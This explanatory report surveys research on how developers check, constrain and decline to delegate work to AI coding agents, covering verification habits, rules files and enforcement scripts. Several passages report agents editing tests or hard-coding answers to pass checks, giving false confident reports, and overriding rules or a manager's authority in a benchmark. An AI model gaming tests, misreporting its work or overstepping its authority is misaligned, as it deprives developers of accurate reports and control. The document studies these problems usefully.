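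The option to adjust the model's predictions made people rely on it more, but Dietvorst and colleagues found no notable differences in people's confidence in the model or their estimates of its accuracy in these two experiments. Participants had also only read about the model's errors, so the results don't show trust recovering after a bad experience. A third experiment came closer to testing that. People first used the model for ten predictions, with or without the freedom to change them, and then learned how well they had done. Those who had been able to make changes were more satisfied, more likely to believe the model predicted better than they did, and more likely to choose an algorithm for the next round.

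Developers have far more control than the participants in these experiments did, since they can edit or reject anything an agent writes. That may help explain why many keep using an agent whose reports they no longer believe, although none of the participants were writing software.

Explanations have had more mixed results. In Shah and colleagues' lecture, the instructor spent ten minutes on how language models produce text, demonstrated Copilot's features and pointed out some of its mistakes. Afterwards, students agreed much more strongly that they knew what Copilot would do next, with the average rising from 2.59 to 3.58, but their overall trust hardly changed. The lecture came before the difficult project, so it prepared students for failures rather than repairing trust after one. Dhuliawala and colleagues cite earlier studies in which inaccurate explanations eroded trust.

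None of these experiments tested the effect of an apology. An apology for a false report gives the user little reason to expect the agent's next report to be true, so if it restored trust, the user could overtrust an agent that had not improved.

Better performance is a sounder basis for trust, but the betting game suggests that it rebuilds trust slowly even in favourable conditions. Participants learned after every question whether the AI had been right, including when they had rejected its answer. A developer who stops giving an agent a certain kind of task gets no such feedback, so the agent could improve at that task for months without the developer seeing any new successes.

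## How do users check an assistant's work?

Developers who keep giving work to an assistant need a way to check that work. They can run the code, read it, compare it with what they asked for, write tests, look things up, or ask another AI or a colleague. Most rely on the quickest of these checks.

*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 527 accounts by researchers who write code, mostly at US universities. Each account described one task done with AI and how the researcher decided whether the result was acceptable. The accounts date from July and August 2025, when 62% of these researchers mainly used ChatGPT and few used agents. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 116 people in Bangladesh, mostly software engineers, and observed 14 developers building a small application with their own AI tools.

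| Check | Researchers, describing one task (O'Brien and colleagues) | Developers, choosing from a list (Latif and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Running the code | 52.8% | 73.3% |
| Reading the code or tracing its logic | 19.4% | 66.4% |
| Consulting documentation or another reference | 8.9% | – |
| Automated tests | 2.8% | 26.7% |
| Asking another person | 2.0% | 20.7% |
| Asking a second AI | 0.4% | – |

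The researchers' percentages are shares of the 506 accounts that were clear enough to classify. They are lower than the other study's partly because people describing one task in a sentence or two leave things out, while a list reminds them of everything they sometimes do. Neither study tested whether people check more after losing trust, so the figures show how common the checks are but not what led to them.

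### Running and reading the code

Running the code is the easiest way to check it. This reveals crashes, missing files and obviously wrong results, but only for the inputs the user tries. In O'Brien and colleagues' study, 31 of the 88 accounts about fixing errors mentioned no other check. When an error message disappears, the fix may have worked, but it may also have hidden the problem or changed something else that was fine.

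Users learn much more from running code if they already know the right answer. One researcher made two small data files "for which the answer was easily determined" and ran the code on them. Others just looked at the output. That may be enough to check a chart's colours, but a chart can look right even when the code has dropped half the data.

Latif and colleagues collected examples of failures that a quick demonstration didn't reveal. One fix silently turned off the program's validation of user input, which a developer who tries the program with sensible input won't notice. In another case, the server and the web page began using different formats for the data they exchanged.

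Users who read code changes can find a deleted validation step without triggering the fault it causes, but reading is slower than running the code and depends on the reader's knowledge and attention. Only 25.0% of survey respondents said they read every line of AI-generated code thoroughly before running it. A further 44.8% said they read the code but expected to miss subtle errors, and 30.2% said they skimmed it or ran it straight away.

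About half of the programmers with at least eight years' experience read every line, compared with roughly one in ten of those with less. But O'Brien and colleagues found that researchers' checks hardly varied with experience. One participant admitted that the more complicated the code gets, "the less I read it", so they read least where errors are hardest to see.

Users also can't easily tell from reading the changes what the assistant left out or how the new code will interact with parts of the system they haven't opened.

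### Comparing the work with the request

Code can run and read well but still do the wrong thing. For example, an agent might build endless scrolling for someone who wanted numbered pages. Users can check the work against each part of their request to find missing features, violated constraints and additions they didn't ask for.

Comparing an assistant's work with the request can't reveal a requirement the user left out. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, interviewed 15 professional engineers about security and then watched them write security-related code with an AI agent. None of them put a security requirement in their first prompt, even those who had just explained the relevant risks in the interview. Their code could have matched their prompts perfectly and still been insecure.

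Users who write tests first have to decide what counts as success before they see the assistant's solution. The software company Salesforce describes a workflow for AI-generated code in which each success criterion becomes a test, and the code is written only after the test is confirmed to fail for the expected reason. The initial failure matters because a test that already passes without the new feature can't show that the feature works.

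Tests are also easy to repeat, so they can catch a later change that breaks something that used to work. But they only cover what somebody thought of testing, and they can all pass even if an untested requirement isn't met, so Salesforce keeps a table that matches every requirement to a test. This comes from the company's own account, which doesn't measure how many errors the method prevents.

An agent that can edit the tests can undermine this check, so the user has to review changes to the tests as carefully as changes to the program. The Decoder's *Study maps developer frustration over AI slop* reports that developers have described agents changing tests.

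About 29% of the researchers said they regularly write unit tests, which check small pieces of a program automatically, but under 3% of the accounts mentioned automated tests of AI output. O'Brien and colleagues may have missed a few automated tests because they counted vague phrases such as "I tested it" as running the code.

### Documentation, other models and colleagues

Documentation helps users catch functions that don't exist, options that have changed and methods that are out of date. These problems are common. Of the people Latif and colleagues surveyed, 75.9% had received a confident answer that was outdated. But users can't learn from a manual whether they chose the right function for their purpose. To check this, some of the researchers compared the output with a published result, a textbook example or an earlier version of their program. These comparisons appeared in 7.5% of accounts.

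Users can ask a second model to check the first one's work. This takes little typing, but someone still has to judge the second model's objections. *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls, 2026) describes a discussion with 22 academics and practitioners at a software-design conference. One participant liked to "throw the requirements between models around and watch them insult each other".

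A second model can catch errors that the first one missed, but it may miss the same kinds of errors, especially if both receive the same incomplete request. If each model catches half of all errors and they miss errors independently, only a quarter get past both. If both catch the same half, though, the second model reassures the user without catching anything more.

Disagreement between answers is more informative than agreement. Bappy and colleagues cite research in which people who saw several answers, some inconsistent, relied less on the AI and understood the subject better. A user who asks an assistant to explain its own code may learn what the code is meant to do, but gets no independent opinion on whether the code does that.

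A colleague may know things that are in neither the code nor the prompt, such as why the team abandoned the same idea last year. Colleagues can also question the request itself. They may still miss subtle errors, particularly if they have little time or assume the author has already checked the details.

Reviewers seem to start out suspicious of AI code. In the survey reported in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 64.9% initially trusted proposed code changes written by AI less than those written by people, while 10.9% trusted them more. But Saarland Informatics Campus' *Software developers show less constructive scepticism when using AI assistants* reports that programmers paired with an AI were more likely to accept its suggestions without critical evaluation, whereas pairs of human programmers asked each other more critical questions. These findings can both be right, since the survey measured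 an attitude and the pairing study looked at behaviour. Both support having code reviewed by somebody who didn't produce it.

### Trust laundering

Developers can use AI code every day without trusting the AI if they trust the tests and reviews that the code has to pass. Scholl, Lammert and Betz (2026) found this among the 26 professional developers they interviewed in six countries, and call it "trust laundering".

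Scholl and colleagues found that these checks form layers. Functional tests show whether the code does its job, an architectural review checks whether it fits the system's structure, and another layer checks whether it follows the team's design principles. The layers complement each other because a function can return the right answer and still duplicate something the system already has.

In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, 48.0% of developers trusted AI output when they could easily verify it.

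The conference participants agreed that checks on AI code should be based on the automated tests and code-analysis tools their teams already used for human-written code. They also checked more thoroughly when mistakes could do more damage. One would accept code without fully understanding it if the possible damage was limited, while another grew more "scared" the closer the code came to a live system with ten million users. Twelve of the 18 participants who answered a questionnaire held academic posts, so the group may not represent ordinary development teams.

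The word "laundering" suggests that once code has passed the checks, its doubtful origin no longer matters. Whether that is reasonable depends on who wrote the checks and what they cover. Passing tests that a team wrote years ago is good evidence that old features still work, but not that a new feature does. If the assistant also wrote the new tests, developers who trust those tests are again trusting the assistant.

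Interviews are a good way to find out how developers reason about trust, but they can't establish how many errors get through the layers of checking. They also don't show that developers added those layers because they lost trust, since software teams tested and reviewed code long before they had AI assistants.

### From writing code to supervising it

Engineers spend more of their attention on checking when an assistant writes more of the code. Vella and Blincoe asked engineers in two questionnaires whether AI had increased or decreased the time they spent on six tasks. In the second, 82% reported spending less time writing code.

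To measure the balance between creative work and checking, the researchers grouped designing, writing and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) as creative tasks, and reviewing, testing and debugging as checking tasks. Engineers rated their time on each task from 1 ("much less") to 5 ("much more"). Among the 88 people with complete answers, the average gap between the checking and creative tasks rose from 0.26 to 0.53 points, a statistically significant shift towards checking. No single task's rating changed significantly.

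These engineers' average for the checking tasks in April 2025 was 2.92, just below "about the same", so the shift doesn't mean that they spent more hours checking than they had without AI. Over the previous six months, that average had risen from 2.77 while the average for the creative tasks had fallen from 2.51 to 2.40, widening the gap between them.

Vella and Blincoe suggest that their six categories did not capture some of the new work. They propose the name "supervisory engineering work" for directing an assistant, evaluating its output and correcting its errors. An engineer who glances at a suggestion and rejects it may not think of that as reviewing or testing.

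In *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), 76 people labelled recordings of their own programming. Those using AI focused more on creating code and on evaluating and verifying the results than those working without it. However, the researchers assigned people who had rarely or never used AI for programming to the group without it, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

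Neither study shows that engineers moved towards supervision because they had lost trust. Even someone who trusts a good assistant as much as it deserves would spend less time typing and a larger share of the day reviewing its work.

### When a check only gives confidence

A verification ritual is a habit of checking an assistant's work, and it may be a good one. When the term is used as a criticism, it means a habit that makes the user more confident without catching the errors that matter.

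Suppose 20% of an assistant's code changes contain a serious error and correct changes always pass the user's check. If the check catches 80% of serious errors, a change that passes has about a 5% chance of containing one. If it catches only 10%, the chance is about 18%. A user who feels equally safe after either check is getting mostly reassurance from the weaker one, because it barely lowers the original 20% risk.

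O'Brien and colleagues found signs of such a gap between confidence and evidence. Researchers in the study rated how confident they were in evaluating the AI's output, and their ratings were not reliably related to which checks they reported or how many. The correlation with the number of checks was 0.05. The ratings correlated more strongly with confidence in the tool (0.33) and in doing the task alone (0.30).

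One explanation is that trust in the tool partly replaces checking. Another is that people who wrote "I ran it" may also have compared the result with what they expected and not mentioned it. Nobody examined the researchers' code, so the study can't show that the confident ones were wrong.

The kind of evidence matters more than the number of checks. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish checks that stay within the exchange between user and assistant from those that use an independent source. References, known results, hand calculations and colleagues appeared in at most a fifth of the accounts, even assuming no account mentioned more than one of them. Running the code and asking the AI to explain it are still useful, but a user can do both without encountering a fact that contradicts the assistant.

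A well-written summary can also make users feel that they have checked the work. One developer told Latif and colleagues about merging a change after only skimming it, because the model had very confidently listed the unusual cases it claimed to handle. "The confident tone did the reviewing for me," the developer wrote. Agents' reports are sometimes false, so reading one is a poor substitute for looking at the work.

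This problem predates coding agents. Bappy and colleagues cite an experiment, published before 2025, in which developers who used an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those who didn't, and were more likely to believe their code was secure.

A check that works for one task can be useless for another. Clicking through a web page can reveal a broken button, but it won't show how the site stores passwords. Users can test their checking habits by naming an error that each check would catch.

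### Evidence that specific checks help

In Latif and colleagues' survey, developers who read code more carefully reported accepting code with hidden bugs less often (a correlation of −0.53, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship). They were also much less likely to accept code because it "looks right" (−0.68). But respondents rated both their own care and their own mistakes, and a generally conscientious developer might read more carefully and also write better requests. Careful reading also doesn't guarantee that a developer will catch every bug, since 99.1% of respondents had at least once accepted AI code that later turned out to have a subtle bug.

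Asking developers or assistants to look for a particular kind of error also seems to help. Some engineers in Bappy and colleagues' study had learned to ask the AI about any remaining security concerns once the code worked. The researchers describe this as effective when the engineers remembered to do it, but with 15 participants and no comparison group, they couldn't estimate how many faults it prevents.

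In *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026) watched 21 people program password storage with AI assistants. Participants tended to put convenience before security, but explicit security instructions steered them towards secure results. In an earlier experiment cited by Bappy and colleagues, developers often accepted insecure suggestions, including an outdated method of protecting passwords, but used less insecure code when they received security prompts and guidelines. Researchers controlled the AI's suggestions in that experiment, so it is stronger evidence that the guidance caused the improvement.

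These studies mostly tested reminders about security, and developers often know more about security than they apply. Reminders may help less with errors that the user wouldn't recognise. To test each habit directly, researchers could plant known faults in an agent's code, randomly assign developers to run the code, read it or have a second model review it, and count how many faults each group found.

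### What checking costs

A check that misses many errors saves time only if the errors it catches would have wasted a lot of time. If 20% of changes contain errors, a ten-minute check that catches 80% of them is worthwhile if a missed error would waste more than about an hour. If the check catches only 10%, a missed error would have to waste more than eight hours.

Measurements of how long checking takes are indirect. Vella and Blincoe cite a randomised trial from early 2025 in which developers took 19% longer when they used AI tools, although they estimated that the tools had made them 20% faster. The 19% reflects all the work, including writing prompts and correcting mistakes, not just checking. The sample was small, and today's agents are much more capable. Still, the gap between estimate and result is a good reason not to rely on developers' impressions of how long checking takes.

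One study found that after GitHub Copilot was introduced, core developers of open-source projects reviewed 6.5% more code, while their output of original code fell by 19%. The 6.5% figure measures how much code they reviewed, not how long they spent reviewing it.

More recent evidence from Sonar and Stack Overflow is based on perception, since neither company timed developers. *AI coding trust gap*, a post by Okuneva, a marketing manager at Sonar, reports that 38% of developers in the company's survey said reviewing AI code takes more effort than reviewing human code. Stack Overflow's *Developers are attached to tools because tools encode trust* (2026) likewise argues that getting code to the point where developers can trust it often takes longer, even when AI produces it faster.

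Checking takes mental effort as well as time. In Vella and Blincoe's study, the share of engineers who said AI had made their mental effort, concentration or feedback worse rose from 14% to 27% in six months, though 84% reported improved productivity both times. Some engineers said they switched tasks more and were less absorbed in their work, but this may be due to supervising AI in general as much as to checking its work.

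Rejecting bad work can be expensive too. One developer in Latif and colleagues' study doubted some code but accepted it without checking it, because he had already paid for the tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge. He planned to fix any bugs later.

Users might check more often if checking took less effort. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that assistants offer a small sample dataset with any code that processes data, so researchers can see what the code does to a few familiar rows. Researchers would still need to work out the right answer for those rows themselves, because an assistant that misunderstood the task could make the same mistake in its example.

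## Why do users repeat instructions and add safeguards?

Checking an assistant's work only catches mistakes after they happen, so users also try to prevent them by telling the assistant what not to do. If the assistant does it anyway, they may repeat the instruction more forcefully or make the action impossible.

### From a request to an enforced limit

Suppose a developer wants a coding agent to fix a bug, not just make the failing test pass by rewriting it.

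The developer could start by typing "do not edit the tests" in the chat. The model reads this as part of the conversation, which makes it less likely to edit the tests but doesn't prevent it from doing so. An instruction given only in the chat may also be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation, a step called compaction, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

An instruction in a rules file lasts longer because Claude Code rereads the project's main CLAUDE.md file after compaction. But the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* warns that the file is context, not enforced configuration, so whether the agent follows it still depends on the model.

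If an agent edits a test despite a rule against it, the developer might repeat the rule in capitals and in several places. This makes the agent less likely to miss the rule, but the agent can still break it. In *ZORO* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026), one programmer said his agent still tried to call the database directly, although his rules file prohibited this "in multiple places".

The next step is to require the agent to get the user's approval before it changes a test. If the user only writes "ask before editing tests" in the rules file, the agent can ignore that too. A permission prompt is stronger because the software that runs the agent pauses the action. But it only works if the user reads the request before approving it, which even careful reviewers in Wu and colleagues' survey often didn't do.

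Finally, the developer can block edits to the tests with a permission rule on the test folder, a script that rejects any set of changes that includes a test file, or an account that lets the agent read the tests but not change them. The block has to cover every way of changing the files, since an agent that can't use its editing tool on a file may still be able to change it by running a command.

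### What rules files contain

Zarzycki's *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) covers 22,854 popular, active projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. In October 2026, 26.3% of them had an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file in their main folder. The median project's instructions ran to 818 words.

Zarzycki used AI models to split the files into statements and classify each one. Of the projects with instructions, 77.8% prohibited something, but prohibitions made up only 15.8% of an average project's directives and were less common than plain instructions. About half the projects had a rule about verifying work before declaring it done. Among files with rules on writing tests, 4.9% forbade weakening a test to make it pass. The figures for particular topics are rough, because the models agreed with each other on a statement's topic much more than they agreed with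 the human reviewer.

Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs*, collected 7,310 rules from 83 open-source projects that used AI code editors such as Cursor. Just over half concerned how to write the code or organise the work. Only 11.5% concerned the AI's conduct, such as telling it not to make assumptions without evidence.

Rules files also tend to grow. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) tracked 247,694 instructions in 1,867 projects. On average, the number of instructions in a file more than tripled over its lifetime, and the median file ended with 39. Developers rarely removed instructions one at a time. About two thirds of the removed instructions disappeared when someone cut at least three quarters of a file at once. In 52 files tracked before and after such a cut, the number of instructions grew by 2.8% with each saved change before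 the cut and 4.8% after it.

Chakrabarti argues that adding a rule is easy, but deleting one safely requires knowing why it is there. Only 0.9% of the instructions included a reason. Developers were also less likely to delete an instruction the longer it had been in the file, the opposite of what we'd expect if they were mainly removing outdated rules. In a simulation where AI models maintained the instructions, recording the reason for each one almost completely stopped the unnecessary growth.

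Not every file grows like this. Cai and colleagues cite earlier research in which most files in Cursor's older .cursorrules format never changed. *A Study of Cursorrules Files in GitHub Open Source Projects* (2026) found these files mainly in small, low-activity projects with a single maintainer, who may have had little reason to update them. Zarzycki studied more active projects, where 81.8% of the instruction sets had changed since their creation.

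### Lost trust or ordinary specification?

A long rules file doesn't necessarily mean that its owner has lost trust in an assistant. Many rules simply give information that even a perfectly obedient agent would need, such as which version of a framework the project uses.

Developers also don't write every line themselves. Of 99 developers surveyed by Cai and colleagues, 72% said they generated rules with AI and then refined them, and 38% adapted rules from other projects or templates. In Zarzycki's census, a third of the instruction sets showed signs of being made with a generator, a tool, shared text or AI, but only 1.0% were near-duplicates of another owner's file. Developers of popular projects therefore seem to start from generated drafts fairly often but rarely copy a whole file.

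Survey answers and project records seem to conflict on whether new rules follow failures. In the same survey, 78% of developers said they changed their rules to correct AI errors, and 48% said they added rules only when the AI made mistakes (they could choose more than one answer). But only 6.3% of the 511 rule changes that Cai and colleagues classified in public projects were corrections. More than half extended the rules to new parts of a project or gave the AI more background.

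Cai and colleagues suggest that developers remember frustrating errors better than routine updates. The two figures also measure different things. A developer who makes one correction and 15 other changes would name correction as a reason in the survey, but corrections would be only 6.3% of their changes. The researchers may also have missed some corrections in the public records, because they had to infer the reasons for changes from the rules, the other files changed at the same time and the developers' short descriptions. Few developers write down what went wrong. In Zarzycki's census, 10.8% of projects cited an incident or other evidence anywhere in their instructions.

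When developers corrected an AI error, they usually added a new rule instead of editing an existing one. Cai and colleagues found this in 22 of 32 corrections. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) describes a private project whose owner did this deliberately and systematically, recording 118 failures and adding rules or automatic checks in response to failures. The project had no automatic way to remove old rules, and the owner pruned them only once.

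None of these studies measured trust. Developers report that they often add rules after errors, but the length of a rules file is weak evidence of lost trust. Better evidence would be a developer strengthening a rule the agent had just broken. Researchers could look for this by matching session logs with the history of the rules file.

### Do rules files help?

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four combinations of agent and model on 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written rules files. Each task was run without a file, with the developers' file and with an AI-generated one. Compared with having no file, the developers' files improved the success rate by 2.4% on average and the AI-generated files lowered it by 2%, but neither difference was statistically significant. The developers' files raised the cost by up to 19%, and the AI-generated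 ones raised it by 23% on average.

The agents didn't ignore the files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python software, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never when it didn't. They also ran more tests and read more files, which helps explain the higher cost.

A rule like "do not edit the tests" may still be useful despite these results. The success rate measured only whether the finished code passed the researchers' tests, so an agent could break a rule about how to do the work and still count as successful. *OctoBench* (2026) scored eight models on both task success and compliance with instructions, and found a systematic gap between the two.

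In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) measured how often coding agents follow instructions in real projects. They used AI-written scripts to check changes made by Copilot, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex against 2,053 instructions. On average, the agents followed an instruction in 59.8% of the relevant changes, but they always followed 54.4% of the instructions and never followed 37.3%.

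Many instructions applied to only a few changes, which makes it more likely that they were always or never followed by chance. But even among instructions that applied to at least five changes, 86% were always or never followed. If every instruction had a 60% chance of being followed each time, that figure would be no more than about 9%. The same instructions therefore seem to fail repeatedly. Faulty scripts could explain part of this pattern, though. Only 71% of the scripts the researchers sampled checked their instruction correctly, and a faulty script may well give the same wrong result every time.

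Adding or changing a rule seems to help. Across 160 rules, Cai and colleagues found that average compliance rose from 49% before developers added or updated a rule to 72% afterwards, although it fell to about 65% by the fourth and fifth changes. The study had no comparison group, and developers may have fixed the code themselves while updating the rule.

In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) told Claude Code to begin every function it wrote or changed with the comment "@tracked". Across 1,650 sessions, the comment never appeared without the instruction. With the instruction, 60% to 68% of functions in the main tests began with the comment. Neither the length of the configuration file, from 25 to 500 lines, nor the position of the instruction made a detectable difference.

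The task mattered much more, with compliance at 71% when the agent built a new dashboard but 45% when it reorganised an existing sidebar. The odds of compliance also fell as the agent worked, by about 5.6% for each further function. McMillan had not planned to test for this decline, and its shape varied between tasks. Still, it could explain why users feel the need to repeat an instruction they gave at the start of a long session.

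### Why many rules are harder to follow than one

McMillan tracked a single rule, but a developer with a long rules file wants the agent to follow all of them. Suppose there are 20 rules, the agent follows each in 95% of sessions, and failures are independent, so that breaking one rule makes it neither more nor less likely to break another. The chance that it follows all 20 is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36, or 36%.

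If an agent follows each of 20 rules 95% of the time, the developer would see at least one violation in almost two thirds of sessions. To follow all 20 in 95% of sessions, the agent would have to follow each one about 99.7% of the time.

Real agents may follow each rule less than 95% of the time. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports that models in OctoBench followed individual rules 80% to 86% of the time. At those rates, an agent given 20 independent rules would follow all of them in only about 1% to 5% of sessions.

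The estimate that the agent follows all 20 rules in 36% of sessions assumes that it breaks each rule independently. If it instead failed to load the rules file in 5% of sessions and obeyed every rule in the rest, it would still follow each rule 95% of the time, but it would follow all 20 in 95% of sessions.

The calculation also assumes that extra rules don't make the others harder to follow. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) found that as the number of instructions grew, models became considerably less likely to follow all of them, while their accuracy on individual instructions declined less. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes an earlier test that gave 20 models between 10 and 500 instructions to include particular keywords. The strongest models' performance stayed steady up to a point and then declined more sharply.

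One reason is that more rules leave more room for conflict. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy, 2025) found that tension between instructions was an important factor in the decline. Conflict doesn't always matter. McMillan found no detectable effect from a second file that contradicted the "@tracked" rule. But it can lower performance. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) gave four agents a 278-word rules file in which a rule to protect against duplicate requests clashed with a rule to do exactly what the task asked. Three agents put the task first. Codex added the protection and scored 67.7% on hidden tests, compared with 99.0% without the file.

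### When repetition helps

Repeating an instruction can help if the model failed to take it in properly the first time. Many language models process text in order, so they read the beginning of a request before they have seen the end. A second copy lets them reread the beginning after seeing the whole request. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) found that repeating the entire request improved results in 47 of 70 tests and worsened none. When the models reasoned before answering, the effect ranged from neutral to slightly positive. The benefit may not carry over to repeating one rule in a long file.

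Repeating an instruction helps much less when every copy fails for the same reason. Suppose an agent is told not to edit the tests but does so in 5% of sessions. In 1% it overlooks the instruction, and in 4% it reads the instruction but edits the tests anyway because it can't find another way to make them pass. If the agent has a separate 1% chance of overlooking a second copy, it will almost never miss both. But it can disregard two copies as easily as one, so the total only falls to about 4%.

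*A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) found that agents rarely looked up a project's rules and often broke rules they had been shown. It tested four agents on open-source projects with policies about AI-written contributions. When the researchers didn't quote the policy, the agents opened the policy file in only 12 of 347 runs. When the researchers quoted a rule requiring contributors to disclose their use of AI, two of the agents complied in more than three quarters of runs. When they quoted a ban on AI contributions, three agents never refused to contribute, and the fourth refused only 10% of the time. Obeying the ban, unlike disclosing the use of AI, means not doing what the user asked.

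*Unfinished-Bench* (2026) gave 12 models workplace tasks that they could complete only by overriding someone else's authority, such as a manager's approval. In almost all the violations, the model had already encountered the rule it broke. In most of the runs checked for this, it had also written the rule down, so another reminder would probably not have helped much.

Users can't assume that an agent will follow a rule more reliably because it is worded more strongly. Tsuchida and colleagues tested four versions of a rule about adding a comment to Python functions. Claude Sonnet 5 complied in 71.6% of sessions when the rule began "Add the comment", but in only 17.3% when it began "Never add or modify a Python function without the comment". For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 78.0% and 70.7%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The study tested only one sentence of each type,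 and "never … without" is more convoluted than a simple prohibition such as "do not edit the tests".

### Why an external check is different

An external check, such as a script that blocks edits to test files, can stop a violation whatever the model's reason for it. If a coding agent tries to edit the tests in 5% of sessions and the script stops it in 90% of those sessions, the edits get through in 0.5% of all sessions. The script can have faults of its own, but the developer can look for them by trying to edit a test.

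Dhuri placed a filter between the agents and a simulated online service. One agent made 11 forbidden requests, and the filter blocked them all. Without the filter, such requests reached the service in seven of 45 runs. Violations were too rare to show whether the rules file made agents less likely to attempt them.

Ma and colleagues' system, Zoro, attaches the relevant rules to each step of the agent's plan and requires the agent to submit code and tests as evidence that it followed them before it can move on. In a comparison covering 36 sessions, rule following rose from 51% to 80%. However, the agent still supplies its own evidence, so the check is less independent than a filter.

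Many rules are too vague, or leave too little trace, for an external check. *TellOnce* (2026), which presents a system that turns users' corrections into lasting rules, found that 19 of 31 rules could not be judged reliably from the agent's visible actions. *ContextCov* (2026) converts rules files into automatic checks but relies on a language model to judge rules about the meaning of a program's design, which brings back some of the uncertainty the checks were supposed to remove.

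The instruction "Do not edit the tests" is unusually easy to enforce, because a script can compare the test files before and after the agent's work. But an agent could obey the rule literally and still get the tests to pass by writing code that returns the expected answers for those cases without fixing the bug. The check also rejects useful edits, so a developer who wants the agent to update an outdated test has to turn it off first.

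## Which work do users refuse to delegate?

Users can keep a task for themselves instead of relying on rules and safeguards to limit how an agent does it. According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of developers who work with AI use it to generate code in areas they know well, and 61% use it for debugging. Only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot the production systems that customers depend on.

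A low figure for deployment doesn't prove that developers refuse to delegate it, because many never deploy software themselves. Others may not have a choice. In the 2025 survey, 28% agreed that their company's security or IT rules did not allow them to use AI agents.

### Tasks developers planned to keep

Stack Overflow's 2025 survey came closer to measuring refusal. It asked whether people mostly or partly used AI for each of 13 tasks, planned to in the next three to five years, or had no plans to. For deployment and monitoring, 76% had no plans to use AI, and for project planning, 69% had none.

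Those percentages are too high because they cover only the 25,349 people who ruled out AI for at least one task and exclude anyone willing to use it for everything. Adding up all five answers for each task gives about 30,000 people per task and a lower rate of refusal.

| Task (2025) | Already use AI, mostly or partly | No plans to use AI, as published | No plans to use AI, among all who answered |
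|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment and monitoring | 10% | 76% | 65% |
| Project planning | 16% | 69% | 59% |
| Committing and reviewing code | 20% | 59% | 50% |
| Testing code | 26% | 44% | 37% |
| Debugging or fixing code | 40% | 36% | 30% |
| Writing code | 47% | 29% | 24% |
| Searching for answers | 59% | 20% | 16% |

Some of these people reject AI altogether. In the same survey, 16% neither used AI tools nor planned to, and 16% ruled out AI even for searching. But four times as many ruled it out for deployment, so most of the people who ruled it out for deployment were open to using it for something else.

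Reported use of AI on production systems was 10% in the 2025 survey and 20% in the 2026 survey. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the 2025 figure includes people who don't use AI and the 2026 question described the work differently. Some increase is plausible, since Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that daily use of agents at work rose from 14% in the 2025 survey to 37% in a smaller one in April 2026. In both years, developers used AI far more for writing code than for running it in production.

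### Why people work without an agent

To find out why developers keep some tasks for themselves, Wu and colleagues questioned current users of coding agents in August and September 2026. They recruited participants through social media posts and referrals, mostly on LinkedIn, and through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies.

The researchers offered $6 for a valid response and had to discard most of the 583 submissions they received. They removed 122 that were incomplete or duplicated, failed an attention check, or had similar faults. They removed another 251 from the social media group that took less than 13 minutes, because completion times in that group formed two clusters that divided at roughly 13 minutes. They removed seven more after a manual review, including one with an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:". That left 203 people. The screening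 may have removed some honest people who answered quickly, but the main results were in the same direction in the social media and Prolific groups.

Respondents could give more than one reason for working without an agent:

- 59% did so when it was faster or easier to do the task themselves.
- 51% did so when they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill.
- 38% did so when guiding and correcting the agent would take more effort than doing the task.

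One way to tell whether a reason for not delegating reflects distrust is to ask if it would disappear with an agent that never made mistakes. Users would no longer need to avoid the effort of correcting the agent, but those who want to practise a skill would still do the work themselves, because delegating it gives them no practice. Speed reflects distrust only in some cases. Changing two words by hand can be quicker than describing the change to even a perfect agent, but a developer who expects to spend ten minutes checking the result will also find it faster to work alone.

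Money matters too, as only 9% said that cost and usage limits did not affect how they used agents.

Even the 38% may include developers who never lost trust and simply expected a lot of correcting from the start. Wu and colleagues did not ask whether a bad experience came before the decision. The survey also excluded anyone who had stopped using agents, so it missed the people who had refused most completely.

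### Does it depend on the task or the person?

Wu and colleagues also asked how much autonomy people gave their agents in 11 development activities, from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work). For testing, 53% of respondents chose 4 or 5, as did 51% for documentation, 39% for security and compliance, and 34% for planning. But people disagreed about every activity. For example, 12% supervised the agent closely during testing, and 13% let it work independently on planning.

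To compare these two kinds of difference, the researchers used a statistical model that treats each rating as a sum:

rating = overall average + developer's tendency + activity's tendency + remainder

The developer's tendency is how far that person's ratings lie above or below the average across all activities. The activity's tendency is how far its ratings lie above or below the average across all developers. The remainder is the part of a rating that neither tendency explains. The model estimates how much each of these three parts varies and divides that by the total variation in the ratings.

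Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in the agent's autonomy and differences between activities for 2.1%, so the developer is a much better predictor of autonomy than the activity.

The remaining 70.3% of the variation may include differences in how individual developers rank the activities. Suppose Ana gives her agent a 5 for testing and a 1 for planning, while Ben does the opposite. Both developers average 3, and so do both activities, so the model would put all the variation in the remainder, even though Ana and Ben each have a firm view about which work to keep. The result therefore shows only that developers don't share a strong ranking of activities. The remainder also includes random error, which the model can't separate from individual rankings because each developer rated each activity only once.

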